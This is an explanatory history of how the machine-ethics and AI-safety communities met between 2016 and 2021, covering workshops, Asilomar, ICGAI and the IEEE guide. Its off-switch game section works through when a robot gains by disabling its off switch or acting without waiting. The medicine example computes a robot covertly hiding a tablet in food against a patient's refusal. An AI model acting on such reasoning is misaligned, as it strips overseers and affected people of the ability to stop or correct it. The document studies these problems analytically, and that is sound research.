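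The organisers missed that date. By November 2019, when the Future of Life Institute published the interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach*, they had settled on Prague for 16–18 April 2020. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* gives an expected attendance of up to 450, including politicians and leading scientists. Experts met in several cities to prepare proposals. GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) describes a meeting in Brussels that February, where the main speakers were Havens, Yampolskiy and Yolanda Lannquist of The Future Society. They discussed four planned sessions, on international governance, hard and soft law, security, and corporate self-regulation.

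The COVID-19 pandemic forced the organisers to call off the Prague meeting six weeks before it was due to start. They moved it to October 2020 and then to May 2021. According to the World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)*, an account by one of the organisers, it became two online events in spring 2021.

The congress had problems besides the pandemic. In *Agile Global Governance*, a Carnegie Council webinar from May 2020, Wallach said that very little had been happening internationally when he started planning the congress. Since then the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum had taken up AI governance, and governments had begun to organise without him. He still believed that momentum had been building before the pandemic. China had promised to attend, and American officials had told him they were considering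 it. He also admitted that the organisers had no authority to decide who represented whom, and that the congress might have a "very limited" result.

The aims had changed by the first online session. In Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), Wallach listed three concerns: how to get the many governance initiatives to cooperate, how to give people outside the powerful countries and companies a real say, and how to rebuild trust in international institutions. Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021) records the second session, which was about who should take part in governing AI. Neither session was about how to build machines that act on human values, which had been the main subject of the second workshop.

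The congress's main proposal, a Global Governance Network for AI, came from an expert meeting at Stanford. ICGAI also supported the UN Secretary-General's plan for an advisory body on AI and took part in the consultations on it. ICGAI did not create the new international body that the workshop participants had recommended. Its website describes it as an initiative "operating in 2018-2021", and its *Events* page lists nothing after the second online session.

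## Learned preferences or explicit moral reasoning: the dispute at the workshops

The main technical disagreement at the Hastings Center workshops was over whether a machine could behave well just by learning what people want, or would also need to reason about right and wrong. Shannon Vallor and Stuart Russell both discussed it in their essays for the project's report. Russell had a formal argument that a machine unsure of people's preferences would usually let them switch it off. The machine ethicists objected that what people want is a poor guide to what is right. Vallor suggested combining the two methods, but the clearest example of such a system came from researchers who are not listed as participants.

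According to Wallach and colleagues, the AI researchers at first doubted that ethicists had much to offer and thought they overcomplicated the issues, while the ethicists found the AI researchers' proposals naive. Vallor described the difference as one of aims. A value-aligned machine could stay "entirely amoral" in its own reasoning, whereas many machine ethicists think a machine may be reliably safe only if it does its own moral reasoning.

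### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for value alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning may end up wanting coffee itself, when it should only learn that the person wants it. Second, watching the person quickly make a cup teaches the robot poorly, because it never learns where the spare coffee is. The robot would learn more if the person stopped to explain and it could ask questions.

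Russell brought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), from a paper he co-wrote, to the workshops. CIRL is a game with two players, a human and a robot, who always receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which the paper calls θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it sees what the human does. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn the human's preferences and the human has a reason to teach it.

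One of the paper's examples concerns office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The reward is

θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples,

where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human prefers paperclips very slightly. If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is simply doing what is best for herself can conclude only that θ is above 0.5. If it began with no idea of θ, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. She would do better to make one paperclip and one staple. This costs her 0.02, but the robot then concludes that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

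Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the robot were not there, and here the human loses about four points under that assumption. CIRL allows her to act differently because she is teaching the robot.

In his essay, Russell argued that such a method was needed because of how his field had defined its goal. AI researchers had called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieved its objectives. People therefore had to supply those objectives, which they are bad at stating. He proposed building machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, even though the machines cannot know for certain what those are.

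### The off-switch game

Russell summed up Omohundro's argument about self-protection by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, before the human can stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human what it proposes to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximize value for the human, but it is unsure how much its action is worth to her.

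Suppose it believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human knows which it is, the three options are worth:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch off: 0

wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human to allow or stop its action, because she stops it only when it would harm her. They also proved that the robot gains by waiting whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The proof resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off.

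People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. A human who decided by tossing a coin would have an *e* of 0.5, so waiting for her would be worth 1 and the robot would do better to act.

The same arithmetic applies to a more confident robot. If the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, waiting for the human is better only when her error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure stops deferring to her once her error rate reaches 5%.

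Sometimes people would want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. They also used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of that model, a person misjudges an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 12% of the time.

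Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure what the human wants, because the robot would then be of little use, especially if it had many actions to choose from. The game also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn only from the human's choice. A robot with another way to learn her preferences might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide what to do. The theorem shows that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept control, but it doesn't guarantee that a real machine will.

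*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later modelled the game as one of incomplete information, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considered people with limited rationality who may be unable to compare their options.

### A patient who refuses medicine

Wallach and colleagues illustrated machine ethics with a robot that brings medicine to someone at home, who then refuses it. The Andersons had already written a program, EthEl, for a case like this. It used the principle that MedEthEx had learned, but it was meant to act on its own conclusions, whereas MedEthEx only advised a health worker.

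None of the principle's three duties is absolute. Susan Anderson explained in the interview by Anderson and colleagues that she followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that any duty can give way to a stronger one in a particular situation. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines, and going without it would be dangerous. The scores might look like this:

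| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program subtracts the second column from the first and checks whether the differences reach the thresholds it has learned, so it doesn't need fixed weights for the duties. In this case it recommends trying again, because fear has made the refusal less than fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to harm.

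If the patient had refused after careful thought because of a settled religious belief, the program would accept the refusal, however dangerous it was. It would also accept a fearful patient's refusal of a medicine that offered a small benefit and did no harm if missed. If missing the medicine would have caused even a small harm, that would have justified trying again. The duty to avoid harm therefore counts for more than the duty to do good, and Susan Anderson noted that Ross held the same view.

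EthEl applied this principle over time. A doctor entered when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours would pass before the harm occurred or the benefit disappeared. The program adjusted the scores over that time. In a simple version, a harm of 2 that develops over four hours adds 0.5 an hour, while the same harm over twenty hours adds 0.1, so the robot would return sooner with the first medicine. EthEl reminded the patient once a reminder was preferable under the principle, and if the patient kept refusing, it told the doctor once that was preferable.

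The Andersons thought such a machine must be able to justify its actions by citing its principle. They argued that people would not trust it otherwise, and that a principle would also help it in situations its designers had not foreseen.

### The same patient and a preference learner

The off-switch game gives a rough idea of what a preference learner would do with this patient. The robot proposes a tablet, and the patient's refusal works like the off switch. The robot could bypass the patient by hiding the tablet in food.

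Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the tablet is worth +10 to the patient, and thinks it is otherwise worth −10. Hiding the tablet then has an expected value of 9. Waiting for the patient's decision has an expected value of 9.5 − 10*e*, where *e* is the probability that the patient decides wrongly. If *e* is 20%, waiting is worth 7.5, so the robot would do better to hide the tablet.

A less crude preference learner would know that people hate it when someone slips medicine into their food. If it has learned that this patient would mind by more than 1.5 points, it will respect the refusal. It could also ask why the patient refused, since CIRL gives the robot an incentive to ask questions.

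But the two methods treat the refusal differently. The preference learner uses it as evidence of what would be good for the patient, and counts the patient's wish to decide as one more preference. A large enough medical benefit can outweigh both. Under the Andersons' principle, a fully autonomous refusal must be accepted, even if the patient is making a mistake. Medical ethics generally gives competent adults the right to refuse treatment, so most doctors would consider the Andersons' program closer to correct on this point.

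The program's own weakness is that someone must specify whether the refusal is autonomous. MedEthEx relied on its user for this, while the doctor entered information about the medicine into EthEl, not about the patient's state of mind. The preference learner has a similar gap because its designers must supply or estimate *e*. Neither method determines how far to trust a frightened or confused patient's decision, which is the hardest question in such cases.

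### Objections to learning preferences

Vallor reported that many ethicists did not think concepts such as justice, dignity and autonomy could be turned into preferences in a utility function. These values conflict, and which should take priority depends on the situation. Nobody may lock an adult in a padded room for safety's sake, but the law requires adults to wear seat belts, and both judgments are defensible. Vallor argued that neither people's stated preferences nor their past behavior reliably shows what they *ought* to do.

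Supporters of value alignment replied that this was the problem they were working on. A machine that locked people in padded rooms would have misunderstood their preferences, so the remedy was to learn them better. This is a good answer to the padded room, where people object to the result, but it works less well when the preferences themselves are bad. Russell acknowledged this difficulty in his essay when he asked whether machines should simply ignore sadism, envy and malice. If they should, designers need a standard for deciding which preferences count, and more data about preferences will not provide it. Susan Anderson made the same complaint more bluntly in 2021, saying that humans "are not ideal beings" and that machines should do better than copy them.

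Supporters of learned preferences can fairly ask whose moral standard the machine should use instead. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik observed that alignment researchers avoid moral theories because philosophers disagree about them, and look for consensus among people's values. They added that someone must still decide which groups to include, and that values keep changing. Both sides therefore have to make moral choices, though machine ethicists make theirs more openly.

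In his essay, Russell raised several more problems for his own approach. People's preferences conflict with one another. A chess player who blunders does not prefer to lose, so a machine has to tell mistakes from choices. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had argued that the self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it can disagree about whether it was worth having, and Russell asked which of them the machine should serve. He presented these problems as research questions rather than objections, and credited the workshops with showing him how closely these questions were connected to the social sciences.

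Another objection is that behaviour does not reveal the reasons for it. Two carers might both leave a patient alone after a refusal, one out of respect for the decision and the other because arguing takes time. A system that has only watched them cannot tell what either would do if the refusal became dangerous. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argued that inverse reinforcement learning misses features of moral judgment such as counterfactuals (what someone would have done in other circumstances) and how norms extend over time. Whether a nurse may give an injection can depend on what the patient agreed to yesterday, which nobody can see by watching the injection. They concluded that a machine must represent norms explicitly to reason with people about morality.

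Vallor drew on their paper in her essay. She added that an agent cannot explain its intentions, answer for the results, negotiate with others or learn from its moral mistakes without access to its reasons.

CIRL addresses part of this objection, since the human can explain and the robot can ask. Its designers also knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. But in their model an explanation is useful only as evidence about θ. It helps the robot predict what the human would reward, but does not by itself give the robot a rule it can state or discuss.

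Russell questioned whether a machine's reasons matter. He imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two young children. Alice does it by reflex. Bob is moved by her situation and considers giving the money to a local shelter instead before giving it to her. Some ethicists would find moral value in Bob's response that Alice's lacks. Russell argued that if Alice and Bob are machines with no experiences, how they decided makes no moral difference as long as the consequences are the same. People build machines to bring about consequences, he reasoned, and should build the ones whose consequences they prefer.

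Russell's example is a convincing argument against the idea that a machine's virtue is valuable in itself. The Andersons would probably have agreed, since they had set virtue ethics aside for machines because they thought only a machine's actions mattered. But the example works only because Russell stipulates that the consequences are identical, and nobody can check in advance what a real machine will do in every situation. If Connie's room at the shelter depended on a donation that night, Bob might give the dollar to the shelter, while Alice would still give it to Connie. How a machine makes decisions is evidence of what it will do next, so even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to examine how it decides.

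### Objections to explicit moral reasoning

Vallor was just as critical of programming moral rules into machines. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, but most people would lie to a murderer who asked where a friend was hiding. No programmer can list every exception to a rule in advance, but a rule without exceptions will conflict with other rules, and there is no accepted rule for ranking them. Vallor expected a machine programmed with moral rules to make serious errors, freeze, or settle conflicts arbitrarily.

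The Andersons had a partial answer, since the duties in their approach could override one another without being ranked in advance. An interviewer asked whether a machine might go back and forth forever between two duties. Michael Anderson replied that if the duties were so closely matched, the machine could pick either when time ran out. Susan Anderson expected machines to work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, each with a limited number of relevant duties. The Andersons also accepted that a machine could not settle questions on which ethicists disagreed.

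This answer is reasonable for a robot that hands out tablets, but the Andersons had not shown how to write or learn principles for a machine that could do almost anything. Many machine ethicists at the workshops doubted that anyone would build such a machine, and worried that talk of superintelligence would draw money and attention away from work on existing systems. Many value alignment researchers thought that even a 1% chance of it justified urgent work, as a 1% chance of a large asteroid strike would. At one workshop, Russell asked whether people would want to start on the problem now if there were a 10% chance of superintelligence within fifty years. Everyone agreed that they should take the possibility seriously, but they disagreed about how much money it deserved.

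Supporters of value alignment also worried that a machine with its own ethics might revise them until they no longer matched human morality or interests. The off-switch game makes this worry more precise by showing that moral confidence can be as dangerous as any other kind. A robot that is certain its moral principle is correct has a *p* of 1, so it gains nothing by waiting for a human and loses whenever the human makes a mistake.

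The Andersons had written that machines need not inherit the selfishness that evolution gave people, and that people could inspect an explicit principle. Their own programs posed no such threat, because they could not change their principles without new training. The worry applies to more ambitious designs that could keep revising their moral views. A preference learner can also drift, by changing the preferences it is supposed to serve. Russell blamed social media algorithms for pushing users towards extreme political views because this made their clicks easier to predict.

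The mathematics of the off-switch game also suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The unknown value of an action could be how right it is, rather than how much someone wants it, as long as the people who can stop the machine judge rightness well enough. A moral machine that was unsure of its principles would then have the same reason to wait for a human as a preference learner has.

### The hybrid proposal

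Vallor suggested a more familiar combination, a hybrid of moral rules and learning. She wrote that inverse reinforcement learning could make rule-based systems less rigid, and that ethicists could help value alignment researchers design reward functions that took more account of context.

The most ambitious version was a machine that would develop virtues much as a child does. It would start with simple rules such as "don't kill", imitate good people, and gradually acquire what John Sullins, another workshop participant, called artificial practical wisdom. Wallach and Allen had proposed something similar in *Moral Machines*, when machine learning was not yet capable of it, and Wallach hoped that it now might be. Vallor called the idea "purely hypothetical" and warned that it might require artificial emotions, which would raise the question of whether it was right to build a machine that could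 suffer.

The workshops' report does not describe anyone building a hybrid. Russell's essay comes closest, with a possible project to develop the kind of digital assistant discussed at the third workshop. The assistant would weigh the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking its user. It would also need constraints to stop it from stealing money or giving away passwords, and a way to avoid pestering other people for its user's benefit. Russell suggested interpreting commands with a method based on what people prefer when everything else stays the same, which is also the basis of Rossi's CP-nets. This would have been a natural subject for the two to work on together, but Russell mentioned no plan to do so.

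Some participants built related systems in their own research. Conitzer's kidney-matching program was a hybrid, though it came from a separate grant. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), by Rossi and her colleagues at IBM, describes an agent that learns one way of behaving that earns as much reward as possible. It learns another from demonstrations of how to obey society's constraints, using inverse reinforcement learning, the safety researchers' favourite method. A third component learns how to blend the two. Because the agent learns its constraints from behaviour as well, it combines two kinds of learning without being given any explicit moral rules.

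The system that best fits Vallor's description came from Tufts University, where Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz worked. None of the three is on the workshops' list of participants, but Selmer Bringsjord is, and Scheutz had written a paper with him on logic for ethical robots. The three accepted a role for learning. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, argued that programming norms by hand would not be enough and that robots would also have to learn new ones from instruction and observation.

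Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, gave the machine a set of explicit norms and had it infer their relative importance from someone's behaviour. They wrote the norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms like "always" and "until". This language can express a rule like "after a refusal, do not give the tablet until the patient agrees", which deals with one of the problems they had found in inverse reinforcement learning. If the person regularly breaks one norm to keep another, the algorithm infers that the second matters more and gives it a higher weight.

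This is close to what the Andersons had done with medical duties, but the weights come from behaviour instead of ethicists' verdicts. People can read and check the rules. The weights are only as good as the person the machine has watched, so the objection about copying imperfect people still applies.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) directly compared the Tufts group's technique for inferring norms with inverse reinforcement learning. Some of the demonstrators followed explicit norms, and others simply maximised a reward. The workshop participants could have run this kind of test together.

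Arnold and Scheutz later wrote in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that no approach to machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, had yet dealt with the spirit of a norm as opposed to its letter. For example, a robot can obey the explicit norm "do not give the tablet until the patient agrees" but violate its spirit by asking every two minutes until the patient gives in.

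## The 2017 Asilomar conference and its AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second large AI conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 160 people came, according to the institute, twice as many as had gone to the first conference, in Puerto Rico two years earlier. They agreed on 23 principles for developing AI, which the California legislature endorsed the following year. Machine ethicists had a larger part in this conference than in the first. Several of the principles deal with human values, but none calls for a machine that reasons about right and wrong.

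### The grantee workshop

The conference followed a two-day workshop where winners of the institute's 2015 grants presented their work. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme. The organisers put Francesca Rossi and Vincent Conitzer in a session on "value learning" with Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge. The five then held a panel discussion on where such research should go next. The session therefore included two of the three machine ethics projects and the grant round's main projects on learning preferences.

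The speakers meant different things by "values". In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute, Rossi suggested using pattern matching to implement virtue ethics, and constraints and optimisation for other ethical theories. She was considering two test cases, driverless cars and a central system that would direct many cars at once, like the navigation app Waze but with control over the vehicles. She wanted ethical principles close enough to working code for manufacturers to adopt, whereas Russell's preference learning did not require such principles.

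Wendell Wallach spoke the next afternoon, in a session on governance and ethics with Nick Bostrom, Heather Roff, Peter Asaro and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. In his talk, "Silo-Busting: Building a Transdisciplinary Community for Beneficial AI", he listed fields that he thought such a community needed, including engineering ethics, forensics, social robotics and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). He said the community was hard to build because people misunderstood each other's terms, disagreed about how difficult the problem was, and were divided between near-term concerns and AGI. He also described divisions between social theorists and engineers, and between people who raised objections and people who wanted ways forward.

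He did not propose a joint research project as a remedy in his slides. Much of the rest of the talk was about the plan he had developed with Gary Marchant for coordinating the governance of new technologies, with AI and synthetic biology as pilot projects. His workshops also turned to governance a year later.

### The main conference

Rossi sat on the seven-member scientific committee, which had included nobody from machine ethics in 2015. Ethics came on the last morning, as it had in Puerto Rico. Wallach, Rossi and Margaret Boden were on a panel called "AI & Ethics" with the philosopher Huw Price and the lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield. Discussion of superintelligence took up all of Saturday afternoon. Bostrom, Russell and Elon Musk were among the nine members of its main panel, and Nate Soares of MIRI was on another about the technical research agenda. Neither panel included a machine ethicist.

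On a generous count, eight of those present had worked on machine ethics or something close to it: Wallach, Rossi, Conitzer, Daniel Weld, Joshua Greene, Asaro, Boden, and Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on robot ethics. Conn does not list James Moor, the Andersons, Colin Allen or Marcello Guarini. Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy came to Asilomar, though none of them is on the list for Wallach's workshops. In the *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin said he had finally met people he had known only online, such as Yampolskiy. He was already following up on ideas for working together and hoped that "projects and funding will materialize".

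The organisers discouraged participants from reporting who said what, so accounts of the discussions are impressionistic. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander described the meeting as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One speaker told of a postdoc who hid his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was also studying it in secret. Alexander thought the organisers had cleverly placed superintelligence between more respectable topics so that sceptics could attend without embarrassment. He called inverse reinforcement learning the cutting edge of the field and mentioned no work on explicit moral reasoning.

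Rossi, by contrast, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview* that she had most enjoyed the days on research, because they showed that ethics and moral agency were subjects for "concrete research efforts" as well as discussion. She credited the grants with making this clear to AI researchers. She also thought nobody could have written the principles in Puerto Rico, where the issues had been much less clear.

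### How the attendees agreed on 23 principles

The organisers began well before the conference by reading existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI. Lin called the result "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier lists, and mentioned those from Stanford, the White House and the IEEE. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes what happened next:

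1. The organisers compiled a long list of views on how people should manage AI and reduced it to a set of principles by looking for overlaps.
2. They surveyed attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily in response.
3. Small groups at Asilomar discussed the revised list. They added several principles, reworded others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees about every version and kept only those with at least 90% support.

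The small groups met over lunch. Alexander's friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to near-fights, but a Harvard professor calmly led Alexander's table through the moral reasoning behind each proposal. One of the blog's readers took the professor to be Greene.

The 90% rule probably shaped the wording. If all 160 people answered the final survey, any 17 of them could have blocked a principle. The eight people close to machine ethics were too few to do this, but AI safety researchers and sceptics about superintelligence may each have been a large enough group. A principle was most likely to pass if people who disagreed could each interpret it in a way they accepted. There is no sign that anybody proposed a principle about machines with moral judgment, and Rossi, Lin, Greene and Alexander do not mention one in their accounts.

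### What each field could read into the principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Five of the principles relate most directly to machine ethics and AI safety.

Under the **value alignment** principle, designers of highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values for as long as they operate. Anca Dragan, who had worked with Russell on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, took this as a warning about badly chosen objectives. She told the institute that robots would not revolt but would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do".

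Rossi called this principle "the one closest to my heart" but thought it should also cover systems that only advise a doctor or another professional. She thought the problem needed solving now, whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. She said people should write down the values that matter for each task and then find out how to embed them in the system. The Andersons worked in a similar way, taking one medical dilemma at a time. Dragan and Rossi could both endorse the principle because it doesn't specify where the machine gets its values.

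**Human values.** AI systems should be compatible with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". Shannon Vallor had reported that many ethicists doubted whether a utility function could capture ideas like these, so this principle suited machine ethicists better than the previous one. But designers can follow it without giving a machine any moral judgment. They can make a hospital database respect patients' rights by building it never to release records without consent, just as the designers of Moor's cash machine made it honest.

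Gizmodo quoted this principle and called it "value alignment", but the principle and value alignment can conflict. An assistant that carried out a bigoted employer's wishes would match the employer's values while violating other people's dignity.

Under the **human control** principle, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, to pursue objectives that people have chosen. Safety researchers could read this as support for off switches and machines that accept correction. The principle leaves little room for machines that set their own moral goals.

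Greene was unsure what would violate this principle, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate every decision to them. In the *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), he gave the example of a walking robot whose operator is happy to let it decide where to put each foot. Open-ended tasks are harder to delegate. A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add "don't murder anybody in the process", because the employee already knows that. Greene asked how anyone could delegate such a task to a machine "without delegating everything". This is a good argument for machine ethics, since a machine that understood the unstated moral limits would be safer to delegate to. Greene concluded only that the principle would become very hard to implement.

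Under the capability caution principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus about them. Yampolskiy, Weld and Rossi all signed the principles but interpreted this one differently. Yampolskiy compared it to cryptography, where researchers prepare for the worst case. Weld agreed with the wording but disliked that, he thought, it implied superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Rossi applied it to AI that assists people, and saw no upper limit to how much such systems could help.

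The principle on recursive self-improvement requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. This describes an intelligence explosion in cautious terms. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who were both on the Asilomar committee, had reported in 2009 that their AAAI panel was sceptical of such an event. The principle's 90% support suggests that opinion had moved, though less than it might seem, because someone who thinks such systems impossible can still agree that they would need strict controls.

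None of the other eighteen principles calls for machines to reason morally either. The one on responsibility makes designers and builders answerable for the moral implications of their systems. The one on research funding includes the question of which values AI should be aligned with, but leaves it to researchers. Implicit ethical agents, in Moor's terms, would satisfy the whole list. The principles also allow an engineer to build an explicit ethical agent as a means of achieving value alignment.

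### Reception

Gizmodo reported that the principles had nearly 2,300 signatures soon after publication, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 5,720. In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution endorsing the principles as "guiding values" for AI and AI policy. It passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August, according to the California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the Senate vote was unanimous.

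The resolution expressed support for the principles but imposed no duties. Kiley, arguing for it to Techwire, relied heavily on the principles' signatories, who included the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple, as well as Musk and Stephen Hawking. In 2023 the Assembly approved a resolution with the same purpose by 74 votes to 0, according to the California State Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), and it then went to a Senate committee. Politicians evidently found the principles easy to support, as one would expect of statements that nine-tenths of a divided conference had already accepted.

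The most common objection to the principles was that they were too vague. Alexander found most of them "generic platitudes" and thought it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) approved of the sentiments but called the principles "Motherhood and Apple Pie" in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, had attended the conference.

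Lin signed the principles but made the most specific criticisms. He pointed out that "beneficial" AI usually benefits some people at others' expense, so an engineer who simply maximises benefit has adopted consequentialism, perhaps without noticing, and may overlook rights. He also questioned the principle that precautions against AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". If a catastrophe that would kill all 7.5 billion people alive has a probability of 0.000001%, the expected number of deaths is 75, which would justify only modest spending. Also counting 10 quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future raises this to 100 million. The principle does not specify which figure to use.

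Lin's most important complaint for machine ethics, which he made to Gizmodo, was that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about value alignment but had spent little time on which values they meant. He said that technologists were uncomfortable with that question, but that a machine perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology.

The organisers defended the principles' vagueness. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped organise the conference, hoped people would interpret "beneficial" in many ways, as long as developers thought about consequences at all. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers called the principles "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion". They also published interviews in which signatories criticised individual principles.

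Greene offered a better defence, arguing that because nobody yet knew which company or country would develop the most powerful AI, people could still agree to share its benefits before anyone had a selfish reason to refuse. This argument works well for the principles on shared benefit and the common good, but less well for value alignment, where the main obstacle is disagreement about which values to use.

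Other critics objected to who had written the principles. Stilgoe and Maynard wanted a more democratic discussion, and Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, counted the principles among many "industry-driven" efforts. The name Asilomar invited comparison with 1975, when biologists met there to set rules for their own genetic engineering research. "Industry-driven" is only partly fair, since a nonprofit ran the conference and most of its scientific committee worked at universities. But technology investors were among the sponsors, and Alexander noted that the attendees were mostly American and European. When the principles came out, Aguirre told Gizmodo that the organisers hoped to involve a very diverse group, but also wanted to "ground the process in the expert knowledge of the AI developers". This approach gave the leading role to AI developers, who, according to Lin, least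 wanted to discuss which values were right.

### Beneficial AGI 2019

The institute returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference on AGI. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, explained that many groups were by then working on the safety of current and near-future AI, so the organisers wanted to look further ahead. They had narrowed their grants programme for much the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies, *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), covers about 135 people, somewhat fewer than at Asilomar.

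Of the eight people close to machine ethics in 2017, who made up 5% of the total, Wallach, Rossi and Greene came back. Conitzer, Weld, Lin, Asaro and Boden are not in the booklet. One newcomer, the Portuguese computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira, had co-written a book on programming machine ethics. With him there were four, about 3% of the total. Yampolskiy, Bostrom and Soares also returned, and Russell's centre at Berkeley sent several researchers.

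The organisers had sought near-unanimity at Asilomar, but this time they chose panel topics on which participants had disagreed most in a survey. One was what goal civilisation should strive for, which Greene discussed with Bostrom and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI. This ethical question concerned humanity's future rather than a machine's decisions. Rossi spoke on what should happen to humans and on cooperation between companies and universities, and Wallach spoke on laws and institutions.

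None of the four gave a talk in the technical safety sessions, which covered topics such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and ways to measure a system's side effects. The sessions included a debate on whether near-term and long-term safety work help or hinder each other, one of the tensions Wallach had listed two years earlier. All four debaters came from AI companies or AI safety institutes.

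## The IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, 2016–2019

Between 2016 and 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest professional society for technology, produced three versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long guide to the ethics of autonomous systems. The first two had separate chapters on building human values into machines and on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. People from machine ethics and AI safety contributed to the same document for about three years, but mostly worked on different chapters. The 2019 edition left out the chapter on AGI.

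### How the committees worked

The IEEE writes technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. According to Newman (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, the IEEE began discussing AI ethics in late 2015 and publicly launched its Global Initiative in April 2016. John Havens, the initiative's executive director, attended the first Hastings Center workshop that month.

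According to IEEE, the initiative's tasks were to write the guide and to propose new standards. Proposing standards gave it an advantage over the other attempts to connect the two fields, because engineers can test a product against a standard. Alan Winfield, the Bristol roboticist known for his work on ethical robots, co-chaired the committee on general principles. In Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), he welcomed the IEEE's international reach, since most earlier efforts of this kind had been national.

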